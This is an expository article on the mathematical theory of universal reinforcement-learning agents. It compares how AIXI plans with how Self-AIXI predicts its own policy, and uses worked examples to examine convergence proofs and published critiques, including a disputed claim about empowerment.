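# Universal agents that predict their own actions

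## How AIXI treats its own actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines two older theories. Solomonoff induction, from the 1960s, predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every computable explanation of it and giving more weight to simpler ones. Sequential decision theory describes how an agent should choose a series of actions when it knows only the probabilities of their outcomes. AIXI uses the first to learn how its surroundings respond and the second to pick the actions that bring the most reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for measuring other agents.

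AIXI assigns a probability to everything that might happen to it, but not to its own actions. Several later agents do predict their own actions, including Self-AIXI, which learns to predict them along with the environment's responses.

### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history h is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts so far. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares this to a turn-based game for two players. The theory allows for environments that the agent observes only partly and for mistakes that it can never undo.

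Each player follows a rule. A policy π gives a probability π(a|h) for each action after each history. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e|ha) for each percept after each history and action, and μ stands for the true environment. Multiplying the two rules together, turn by turn, yields a probability for a whole history:

ν^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) ν(e₁|a₁) × … × π(aₜ|h) ν(eₜ|haₜ)

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, sort these factors into two piles, the agent's and the world's:

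ν^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁…aₜ || e₁…eₜ₋₁) × ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ)

ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ), or ν(e||a) for short, is the probability that the environment produces the percepts e₁…eₜ if it is given the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. Each percept may depend on the actions up to and including its own step, but not on later ones.

The expression ν(e||a) gives the probability of the percepts e when the actions a are taken as given. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, warn against reading it as a joint probability of actions and percepts. With two possible actions and three steps, for example, there are eight action sequences. For each of them, the probabilities of all the percept sequences add up to 1, so the sum of ν(e||a) over both actions and percepts is 8. The history distribution ν^π does sum to 1, and it gives the probability that the agent takes a certain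 action at step three, which cannot be computed from ν(e||a) alone.

(In the full theory the percept probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program can stop producing output. Mathematicians call such an object a semimeasure, and one can read the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends.)

The agent's aim is reward, with sooner rewards counting for more. Fix a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V^π_ν(h) of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, is the expectation of

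(1−γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

where the factor 1−γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q^π_ν(h,a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Each quantity determines the other:

V^π_ν(h) = Σₐ π(a|h) Q^π_ν(h,a)

Q^π_ν(h,a) = Σₑ ν(e|ha) [(1−γ)r + γV^π_ν(hae)]

AIXI changes the first line, which averages over what the agent might do, and keeps the second, which averages over what the world might do.

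### Learning about the environment

AIXI does not know μ. It starts with a class of candidate environments, gives each a positive prior weight w(ν), and predicts with the weighted average, the environment mixture ξ:

ξ(e||a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e||a), summed over the class

After each percept the weights change by Bayes' rule. In the form that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, use, the new weight of ν is its old weight times

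ν(eₜ|haₜ) / ξ(eₜ|haₜ)

An environment that gave the percept a higher probability than the average gains weight, and one that gave it a lower probability loses some.

Only percept probabilities appear in that ratio. If one starts instead from whole histories generated by some policy π, Bayes' rule gives ν the weight w(ν)ν^π(h)/ξ^π(h) after history h. By the two-pile formula, the numerator and denominator both contain the factor π(a||e), which cancels. The weights are therefore the same whatever policy produced the actions and however surprising they were. This cancellation depends on every hypothesis in the class being an environment of the form ν(e||a), which assigns no probabilities to actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyzes the case where the hypotheses are distributions over whole histories, and the weights do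 update on the agent's actions.

For example, an agent might face two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 1 in the "generous" world and always gives 0 in the "stingy" world, and the agent assigns each world a weight of one half. If the agent pulls the right lever and gets 1, the weight of the generous world doubles from one half to 1, because that world gave the percept probability 1 and the mixture gave it one half. If the agent pulls the left lever, it gets 0.6, which both worlds gave probability 1, so the weights do not change. The agent's action therefore determines which evidence it receives, but the choice itself is never evidence about which world it is in.

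AIXI proper uses the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, in a sense explained later. The weight of ν is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter uses an equivalent formulation with deterministic programs that read actions and print percepts. AIXI then learns by discarding the programs that no longer fit the history.

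### Planning without a self-prediction

AIXI is the policy that is optimal in ξ. After history h it takes the action with the highest Q∗_ξ(h,a), the Q-value in the mixture when the best possible policy follows. For an agent that lives two steps and doesn't discount, this comes to

a₁ = argmax over a₁ of Σ ξ(e₁|a₁) [ r₁ + max over a₂ of Σ ξ(e₂|a₁e₁a₂) r₂ ]

where the first sum runs over e₁ and the second over e₂. One reads it from the inside out. For each way the first step could go, work out the expected second reward of every second action and keep the largest. Add the first reward, average over first percepts, and compare the first actions. Longer lives add more layers of the same kind, a maximum over actions and then an average over percepts.

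In the lever example, suppose the agent pulls right first. In the generous world it gets 1, learns which world it is in, and pulls right again for another 1. In the stingy world it gets 0 and switches to the left lever for 0.6. The average of 2 and 0.6 is 1.3. If it pulls left first, it gets 0.6 and learns nothing, so its best second move is left again, for a total of 1.2. The agent therefore pulls right first, even though the left lever gives a higher average reward on that step (0.6 against 0.5). It needs no added curiosity bonus to do this, because the inner maximum already accounts for how what it learns at step one changes the best action at step two.

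The formula also shows why AIXI needs no probabilities for its actions. Past actions are inputs, recorded in the history, and AIXI compares the possible present actions to choose one. For each future action, the formula takes a maximum where the general formula for V took an average weighted by π(a|h). AIXI therefore assumes when planning that it will take the best action at every later step, whatever has happened by then.

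If the agent with the levers expected to choose its second action by tossing a coin, it should pull left first, because pulling left would be worth 1.15 and pulling right 1.05. Pulling right would still show it which world it was in, but it would not use that knowledge when tossing the coin, so the second step would be worth 0.55 on average whichever lever it pulled first. An agent's forecast of its own later behaviour can therefore change which action it should take now, and Self-AIXI uses a learned forecast of this kind.

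Within the model, AIXI's assumption about its future actions is justified. At the next step the agent will have the same mixture, updated on one more percept, and the same discounting, so the action that looked best in advance for a given history will still look best when the agent reaches that history. If two actions tie, either is equally good. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that reaching a history does not change what the agent had planned to do there, provided that its discounting never reverses its preferences over time. The argument also requires that nothing disturb the agent's later computations. AIXI's environments can only send it percepts, so they cannot damage the agent or rewrite its policy. What this picture leaves out is discussed in a later section.

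*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is "optimal" in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

### When learning succeeds

Most results about these agents show that a mixture's predictions get closer and closer to the truth. The proofs rely on three ideas.

A distribution Q dominates a distribution P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ cP(x) for every finite sequence x. Game theorists then say that Q has a grain of truth. A mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's prior weight as c. Because the same c must work for sequences of every length, dominance requires more than giving every sequence positive probability. For example, a coin that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time both give every finite sequence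 of tosses positive probability, but neither dominates the other. A forecaster committed to the wrong coin is as wrong after a million tosses as at the start.

The total variation distance between two forecasts P and Q after history h is the largest gap |P(A|h) − Q(A|h)| over all events A, including events about the infinite future such as "the reward is 1 from now on". It ranges from 0 to 1. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two forecasts are within distance d of each other, the values computed from them differ by at most d.

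The third is the theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If Q dominates P, the total variation distance between their forecasts goes to zero with P-probability 1. (A weaker condition is enough: every event with probability zero under Q must have probability zero under P.) For any policy π and any true environment μ in AIXI's class, the mixture satisfies ξ^π ≥ w(μ)μ^π, so ξ^π merges with μ^π, and the agent's estimate of the value of π converges to the true value.

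The result is limited because the same π appears on both sides of that inequality. The agent learns to predict what happens under the policy it follows, but it may stay wrong forever about the actions it avoids. Suppose the agent in the lever example lives forever with γ = 0.9, and the weight of the generous world is lowered to 0.1. Trying the right lever once and then doing whatever is best has a value of 0.586, while pulling left has a value of 0.6. So the agent pulls left, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step. Its predictions about its own future are all perfect, but if the world is generous, it gets 0.4 less reward at every step than it could.

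The full AIXI has the same problem, despite its vast class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a past conjecture that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this. Leike went further and constructed a "dogmatic prior", which keeps the agent following a chosen bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to its prior, and a proof that another agent converges to AIXI establishes only the same relative optimality.

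### How hard AIXI is to compute

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) sets out three grades of computability that recur in this field. A quantity is computable, in the sense used here, if a program can calculate it to any requested precision ("estimable" in the paper). It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce approximations that converge to it from below, without showing how far away they still are. It is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually converge to it, though they may go up and down along the way and there is no way to tell when they are close.

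AIXI's candidate environments are the lower semicomputable ones, and ξ is lower semicomputable too, but Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's policy. Then we could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever after the first departure. This environment is computable, so it is in AIXI's class with some weight w > 0. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI never departs from its own policy and always gets 0. Its predictions merge with the truth, so its estimate of its own future reward falls towards 0. But every percept was certain under this environment, so the environment's weight never drops below w, and AIXI's estimate of the value of departing is always at least w. Once its estimate for following the policy is below w, AIXI should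 depart. It can't both depart and follow its policy, so the program can't exist.

The same paper shows that AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not even limit-computable, at least for some choices of the universal machine that fixes the prior. One difficulty is detecting ties, since finding out that two actions are exactly equally good is not trivial, even though choosing between them is. A limit-computable version exists if one settles for a policy within some small ε of the best and counts rewards slightly differently when the environment may end.

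Exact AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers. Leike notes that this excludes environments containing a second AIXI from its class. This limitation is tolerable when AIXI acts alone, because it does not predict its own policy.

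## How Self-AIXI predicts its own policy and what it maximises

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to learn about its environment exactly as AIXI does, and also to predict its own future actions from its past ones. It uses these predictions where AIXI would work out the best action for every later step.

### The policy mixture

The agent starts with a class of candidate policies and gives each one a positive prior weight ω(π). It predicts its next action with the weighted average, the policy mixture ζ:

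ζ(a|h) = Σ ω(π|h) π(a|h), summed over the class

After each action the weights change by Bayes' rule. The new weight of π is its old weight times

π(aₜ|h) / ζ(aₜ|h)

This is the same rule used for environments, but with the roles of actions and percepts swapped. Percepts do not change the policy weights, just as actions do not change the environment weights. A percept can still change what a candidate policy will do next, because policies depend on the whole history. Catt and colleagues see this separation as a safety benefit because people can examine the agent's self-model apart from its model of the environment.

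Self-AIXI computes its own policy, but it is uncertain about what it will compute later, after histories it has not yet reached. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to how people plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### One maximum instead of many

AIXI and Self-AIXI differ in how they value a history:

AIXI: V∗_ξ(h) = maxₐ Q∗_ξ(h,a)

Self-AIXI: V^ζ_ξ(h) = Σₐ ζ(a|h) Q^ζ_ξ(h,a)

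Both value an action in the same way, by averaging over the percepts that ξ predicts. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q^ζ_ξ(h,a). For an agent that lives two steps and doesn't discount, the whole rule is

a₁ = argmax over a₁ of Σ ξ(e₁|a₁) [ r₁ + Σ ζ(a₂|a₁e₁) Σ ξ(e₂|a₁e₁a₂) r₂ ]

where the sums run over e₁, a₂ and e₂ in turn. AIXI's formula has a maximum over a₂ where this one has an average under ζ. In a longer life, every maximum after the first becomes an average in the same way.

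An average is easier to estimate than a maximum. One can estimate the average by sampling actions from ζ and percepts from ξ, adding up the rewards, and repeating the simulation until the mean settles down. Finding a maximum requires comparing the alternatives at every future branch. Self-AIXI therefore still looks ahead, but it does not optimise over future actions. Kim and Lee point out that it also still needs a model of the environment. Their own agent does without one by predicting its future reward directly from the history and the action. With universal classes of policies and environments, exact Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI.

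Self-AIXI maximises the value of one free choice followed by ζ. The best of several numbers is never below their weighted average, so this value is at least V^ζ_ξ(h), the value of following ζ from the start. Dynamic programming calls such a change a policy improvement step, and the agent makes one at every history. Departing from ζ once is at least as good as never departing, departing at the next step as well is at least as good as departing once, and so on. The policy Self-AIXI follows is therefore at least as good as ζ, as judged by ξ. This argument applies because ζ, although it learns, is a single fixed rule from histories to probabilities. However, the value the agent computes for an action is the reward it should expect only if ζ predicts its later behavior correctly.

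In the lever example, with both worlds equally likely, Self-AIXI's first pull depends on that prediction. Suppose that ζ gives probability p to the better lever at the second pull, whatever happened at the first. Then pulling right first is worth 0.8 + 0.5p, and pulling left first is worth 1.1 + 0.1p. AIXI takes p to be 1 and pulls right. Self-AIXI pulls right only if p is above 0.75. Below that, the predicted chance that it will use the information is too small to make up for the right lever's lower expected reward on the first pull.

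### Learning to predict its own improvements

Catt and colleagues took the idea from two game-playing programs. One of them, AlphaZero, has a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search uses both to decide which continuations to examine, then returns its own move probabilities. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes how training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities resemble those of the search and its estimate resembles the final result. The adjusted network guides the search in later games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting from random parameters and playing only against itself, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours.

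MuZero does the same with a learned model of the game. Its network learns to predict how often the search visited each action at the position where the search began, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) gives evidence that the network absorbs much of the search. A trained MuZero still played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man well when it chose its moves from the network alone, and extra search helped only slightly, up to about 100 simulations. Search made much more difference in Go.

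A pure planner such as AIXI discards its earlier work and plans again after every percept. AlphaZero and MuZero store that work in a network. Catt and colleagues observe that this practice was successful but rested on heuristics, and they wanted a universal agent about which they could prove something. In Self-AIXI, a Bayesian mixture ζ replaces the network, and the search shrinks to a single comparison of actions. Unlike MuZero's network, which learns from the search's whole distribution over actions, ζ learns only from the action the agent took.

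An example shows how a single comparison can add up to planning. Suppose the agent with the levers plays its two-pull game repeatedly, with a freshly drawn world each time, and counts only the reward of the current game. Its class contains two policies, "careless" and "sensible". Both toss a coin for the first pull. At the second pull, careless tosses again and sensible takes the better lever. Sensible starts with a weight of 0.1, so p is 0.55 and the agent pulls left first. At the second pull no later actions matter, so the agent takes the better lever, which is left again. Sensible gave that action probability 1 and careless gave it one half, so the odds in favor of sensible double from 1:9 to 2:9.

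After four games the odds are 16:9 and p is 0.82. Pulling right first is now worth 1.21, against 1.182 for left, so in the fifth game the agent pulls right first, as AIXI would. It still optimises only one action at a time, but it now plans two steps ahead because ζ has learned to predict that the agent will choose well at the second step.

This worked because the sensible policy acts sensibly after either first pull. In the first four games the agent always pulled left first, so it never saw how it behaves after pulling right. If most of the weight had been on a policy that is sensible after a left pull but careless after a right pull, the agent's actions would have confirmed that policy too, and it would have kept pulling left. Whether Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI depends on ruling out such cases.

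If the class contains all computable policies, Catt and colleagues argue, ζ can represent the evaluation and improvement of policies within itself. It could then predict what the improvement step will choose even after unfamiliar histories. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls agents of this kind "self-learning aware", because they expect their future selves to keep improving. It also gives an intuition for the effect of this, using related agents that search k steps ahead and then rely on their self-model. Once the self-model has learned to predict the results of a k-step search, searching k steps on top of it amounts to searching 2k steps. The self-model then learns to predict the results of this deeper search, and the effective search depth keeps growing. All this assumes that the class contains the agent's own policy, which is hard to arrange.

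Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an existing approximation of AIXI, which combines tree search with a fast method for averaging over simple predictors. The original version chooses actions at random when it simulates the future beyond its search tree. Their modified version draws those actions from a learned prediction of its own behavior. Both ran for 10,000 steps on five small tasks, with 500 simulations per step. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

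| Task | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction clearly helped on three tasks and made little difference on the other two. Each task had only one run, so small gaps aren't evidence of a difference, and random simulation is a weak baseline. Both versions also kept their tree search, so the experiment is better evidence for using a self-model inside a search, as MuZero does, than for replacing the search with Self-AIXI's single comparison.

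### Does the agent update on the action it is considering?

Catt and colleagues also write the Q-value in a second way, as their equation 3:

Q(h,a) = Σ ω(π|h) Σ w(ν|h) Q^π_ν(h,a)

where the first sum runs over policies and the second over environments. This looks like a harmless rewriting. One works out the value of action a for each pair of a policy and an environment, and then averages using the current weights. For environments that is correct, because an action doesn't change their weights. But an action does change the weights of the policies. Once the agent has taken action a, ζ predicts its later actions with the weights

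ω(π|ha) = ω(π|h) π(a|h) / ζ(a|h)

If ζ gave a positive probability to a, the value of taking a and then following ζ is the same double sum with ω(π|ha) in place of ω(π|h).

Wyeth and colleagues say in a footnote that equation 3 has the wrong coefficients, because it doesn't update on the latest action, and that it is probably not what Catt and colleagues intended. Their own definition of Self-AIXI predicts each later action from a history that includes the candidate action.

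The two formulas can recommend different actions, for example in a game with actions L and R and no discounting. Playing L first gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the game. Playing R first leads to a second choice, where R gives a reward of 1 and L gives 0. The agent considers two policies. Policy 1 has weight 0.9 and plays R with probability 0.1 at each step. Policy 2 has weight 0.1 and plays R with probability 0.9 at each step.

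Under equation 3, R is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That is less than 0.2, so the agent plays L.

With the update, the agent works out what it would believe about itself after playing R. Each policy contributes 0.09 to the mixture's probability of 0.18 for R, so the two policies would have equal weight after R. The agent would then expect to play R again with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. R is therefore worth 0.5, and the agent plays it. AIXI values R at 1 because it assumes that it will make the right choice at the second step.

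AIXI's figure is accurate for all three agents. If Self-AIXI reaches the second step, it will compare 1 with 0 and play R, whichever formula it uses. Both formulas underrate R because neither candidate policy describes an agent that always takes the better action.

The example also supports the view that equation 3 was a slip. Catt and colleagues say that the agent's choice necessarily improves on ζ, meaning that the highest Q-value is at least V^ζ_ξ(h). The expected value in this game is 0.19 under policy 1 and 0.83 under policy 2, so following ζ is worth 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.254. Under equation 3 the highest Q-value is only 0.2, so the agent's choice is worse than following ζ. With the update, the highest Q-value is 0.5 and the inequality holds, as it always does. Under equation 3, the agent also evaluates R using a prediction of its own behaviour that it would abandon as soon as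 it played R.

Updating doesn't remove self-distrust in every case. If policy 1 starts with a weight of 0.99, R is worth only 0.17 even with the update, so the agent plays L. If the agent plays the game repeatedly and maximises only the current game's reward, each L it plays increases policy 1's weight further.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, equation 3 would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist, while the updated value makes it an evidential one. In this game, the action is evidence only about the agent's own policy. Whether it can also be evidence about the world is a harder question. From here on, Q^ζ_ξ means the updated value.

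### Does Self-AIXI maximise empowerment?

Under either formula, Self-AIXI pursues only reward. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that it is also driven to control its surroundings, and that universal agents therefore tend to seek power even when power brings no reward.

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens. Let z be the agent's next k actions and h′ the situation they lead to. The empowerment I is the largest average value of

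ln [ p(z|h′) / p(z|h) ]

that any way of choosing the actions can achieve. It is high if the outcome reveals a lot about which actions the agent took, and zero if every action leads to the same outcomes. The backward probability p(z|h′) is usually hard to compute, so researchers put an approximation q(z|h′) in its place. The result, variational empowerment, falls short of the true quantity by an amount that measures how far q is from p. If q is exact, the shortfall is zero.

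Hayashi and Takahashi's argument has three premises. They write Self-AIXI's rule with an extra term, so that the agent maximises

Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) − λ ln [ π∗(a|h) / ζ(a|h) ]

where π∗ is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of the term. They then identify p(z|h′) with the probability that π∗ takes the actions z, and q(z|h′) with the probability that ζ gives them. That turns the shortfall into a sum of divergences between π∗ and ζ. Finally, they take it that ζ converges to π∗ as the agent learns. The divergence then goes to zero, variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and they conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment.

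The extra term is not part of Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi describe it as an existing part of the framework, but they also note that the original agent is the case λ = 0, where the term vanishes. The term is meant to push the agent towards π∗, but a positive λ works against this by subtracting the most from actions that are much more likely under π∗ than under ζ. If π∗ always takes a single action, as AIXI does when there are no ties, the logarithm is minus infinity for every other action, so the rule gives an infinite bonus to actions that the optimal policy never takes. The paper's appendix introduces λ as positive and later calls it negative. A negative λ would fix the direction, but the agent would then copy π∗, which it could only know by doing the planning that Self-AIXI is meant to avoid.

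The second premise mixes up two kinds of probability. Empowerment depends on how well one can infer the actions from their outcome, whereas π∗ and ζ give the probabilities of what the agent will do next, given the history so far. A good forecast of the agent's choices does not show how much those choices affect the world. The paper's notation adds to the confusion because its h′ is a history that already lists the actions, so one can read them off it even if they had no effect on anything else.

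The convergence result that Hayashi and Takahashi cite for the third premise is about values. If two actions are equally good, ζ and π∗ can keep making different choices between them forever without losing reward.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Bringing ζ closer to π∗ makes variational empowerment a better estimate of I without increasing I. An agent whose actions have no effect has zero empowerment, and a perfect self-model would only make the estimate exactly zero. Similarly, if AIXI can enter either a bare cell with a reward of 0.9 at every step or a workshop full of tools where the reward never exceeds 0.5, it enters the cell. A self-model that learns to predict this perfectly brings the divergence to zero, even though the agent has given up most of its control.

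Hayashi and Takahashi consider two regions that give the same short-term reward, one of which allows more actions. They say that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more actions. But AIXI also prefers that region if the extra actions could bring more reward later, because it maximises over later actions and so counts the value of having a choice. Self-AIXI counts that value only as far as ζ predicts that it will choose well, which is why it valued R at 0.5 in the L/R game, while AIXI valued R at 1. If the extra actions could never bring more reward, both agents would be indifferent, while an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus would still prefer the region with more actions because of that bonus.

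## Whether Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's choices eventually become as good as AIXI's. Let πS be Self-AIXI's policy. The gap V∗_ξ(h) − V^πS_ξ(h) is the expected reward, under Self-AIXI's own environment mixture, that it gives up by not switching to AIXI after history h. Their main theorem is that this gap goes to zero on average as the history grows, under three assumptions. The true environment must be in the agent's class of environments, πS must be in its class of policies, and its self-model must be fairly good even after actions that it doesn't take. The proof relies heavily on the third assumption, which fails for some universal priors.

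### The convergence proof

The proof first shows that the self-model ζ learns to predict the agent's own actions. If the agent's actual policy πS is in the policy class, then ξ^ζ, in which the agent acts as ζ predicts, dominates ξ^πS, in which it follows πS. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that the total variation distance between their forecasts goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The same argument, with policies and environments swapped, shows that ξ learns to predict the environment.

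Once ζ predicts the agent well, the agent gains little by improving on ζ for a single step. If d(h) is the distance between the two forecasts after history h, then

0 ≤ maxₐ Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) − V^ζ_ξ(h) ≤ V^πS_ξ(h) − V^ζ_ξ(h) ≤ d(h)

The difference on the left is the one-step gain, which is what the agent gets by choosing one action freely and then acting as ζ predicts, minus what it gets by acting as ζ predicts from the start. The last inequality holds because values computed from two forecasts differ by at most the distance between the forecasts.

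Catt and colleagues write the middle step of the proof as V^πS_ξ(h) = maxₐ Q^ζ_ξ(h,a). This equality is false in general, because V^πS is the value of choosing freely at every step, while max Q^ζ allows only one free choice. In the L/R game, Self-AIXI with the updated Q-value expects 0.5 from playing R, but it then plays R again and gets 1. The proof still holds because it only needs V^πS to be at least as large as max Q^ζ, which follows from the policy improvement argument. The proof also needs the updated Q-value, because under equation 3 the agent can do worse than ζ, as it does in the L/R game.

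A small one-step gain does not yet mean that the agent is close to AIXI, because many small improvements could add up. Lemma 15 in the paper deals with this. Let G(h) = V∗_ξ(h) − V^ζ_ξ(h) be the shortfall of the self-model, meaning how much worse it is to act as ζ predicts than to act as AIXI would. Self-AIXI is at least as good as ζ, so its own gap is never larger than G(h). For every history,

G(h) ≤ [maxₐ Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) − V^ζ_ξ(h)] + γ maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e|ha) G(hae)

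The bracket is the one-step gain. The other term comes from comparing AIXI's Q-values with those under ζ. For any given action, both Q-values include the same immediate reward, so they differ only by the discounted shortfall at the next step.

Now average over the histories that Self-AIXI would produce in ξ. After enough learning, the average one-step gain is below any β > 0 that we choose. The other term is harder to control, because it involves the action after which the shortfall is largest, and the agent may never take that action. This is where the assumption about untaken actions comes in. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on, the average shortfall after the worst action is at most 1+α times the average shortfall after the action that the agent takes, for some α with γ(1+α) < 1. If g is the largest average shortfall at any later time, then

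g ≤ β + γ(1+α)g, and so g ≤ β / (1 − γ(1+α))

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the bound is 0.01/0.055, or about 0.18. The agent could be gaining only 0.01 from its latest improvement and still have a value 0.18 below AIXI's. With α = 0.1 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because all values lie between 0 and 1. But for any allowed α, the bound goes to zero as β does.

This average is over histories in ξ, but the agent acts in μ. Since ξ^πS gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ^πS gives it, the average gap in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the average gap in ξ, so it also goes to zero. But if the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the factor 1/w(μ) is 2^100, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

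### What matching AIXI would be worth

Even in μ, the theorem compares the two agents by the values that ξ assigns to them. To show that they earn the same reward in μ, Catt and colleagues also assume that ξ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over. Merging doesn't guarantee this, because ξ learns only about the policy in use. Suppose ξ rates two levers equally, Self-AIXI always pulls the left one, and AIXI would pull the right one. ξ then assigns both agents the same value, but the right lever may actually be much better or worse than the left.

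In some classes of environments, a single policy can learn to act optimally whichever environment it is in. One example is ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to any situation. AIXI learns to act optimally in such classes, and Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI does if ζ is already almost as good as the learning policy after every history. This condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, and they had not found interesting classes that satisfy it.

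Matching AIXI guarantees less in the class of all computable environments, because AIXI itself can keep acting badly there. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones must soon start exploiting what it knows, so it explores too little to overcome the biases of its prior.

### The assumption about untaken actions

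The condition γ(1+α) < 1 requires α < 1/γ − 1, which is 0.111 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. For the more patient agent (γ = 0.99), the shortfall after the worst action can be only about 1% larger than the shortfall after the action taken. But ζ learns from the actions the agent takes, so it may have no evidence about how the agent would behave after any other action.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and point out that nobody has shown it for any combination of policy and environment classes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, goes further, objecting that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". The condition limits only the ratio of two shortfalls and doesn't require either to be small. But if the shortfall after the agent's own actions goes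 to zero, the condition requires the shortfall after every other action to go to zero too, on average, which is a strong assumption about situations the agent never enters.

The condition can also fail for an agent that acts perfectly. Suppose an agent rightly never steps off a cliff. Its self-model correctly predicts what the agent does on its actual path, but wrongly predicts that the agent would panic in the ravine below. The shortfall is zero on the path and positive in the ravine, so no α is large enough to satisfy the condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

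### How low expectations confirm themselves

Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which the failure does matter. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would swim may stay where it is and never find out whether it would.

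We can put numbers on this. Staying pays 0.5 per step and jumping pays nothing on that step. In the water, swimming pays 1 from then on, and sinking pays 0 from then on. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 0.5, while jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. The agent knows all of this. It considers two policies that it might be running:

- "Cautious" has weight 0.99. It always stays on the island, but it would swim if it were in the water.
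- "Reckless" has weight 0.01. It tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to jump, and in the water it swims with probability 0.1.

To value a jump, Self-AIXI works out what it would believe about itself after jumping. Cautious never jumps, so all the weight would go to reckless. The agent would then expect to swim with probability 0.1, which makes the jump worth only 0.09, so it stays. Each time it stays, the odds of reckless halve. But the jump is still worth 0.09 however small the weight on reckless becomes, because reckless is the only candidate that ever jumps.

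Self-AIXI's policy is in its class here, since it acts exactly as cautious does. It stays on the island, and in the water it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. Its predictions of its own actions become almost perfect, and the one-step gain goes to zero. Yet it gets 0.5 forever, while AIXI would jump and get 0.9. The off-policy condition fails by a wide margin. The self-model's shortfall is 0.9 in the water and approaches 0.4 on the island, which would require an α of at least 1.25, but the limit is 0.111.

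An agent that used equation 3 would jump, because it would keep the weight of 0.99 on cautious when valuing the jump. But it can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose both candidates always stay on the island, and the one that would sink after a jump has a weight of 0.6. Equation 3 values the jump at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the agent stays. Staying never changes the weights, because both candidates predict it.

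AIXI can also get stuck, as it did with the levers, but only because it is wrong or unsure about the world. The agent on the island knows everything about the world and is wrong only about what it would do in the water.

Wyeth hoped to replace the off-policy condition with an assumption of self-trust. The proposed theorem was that an agent is close to optimal if its prior gives the combination of the true environment and its own policy a weight of at least 1−δ, for a small enough δ. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions that it doesn't take. This happens on the island, where the agent gives its true policy a weight of 0.99 and would still stay even if that weight were 0.999999.

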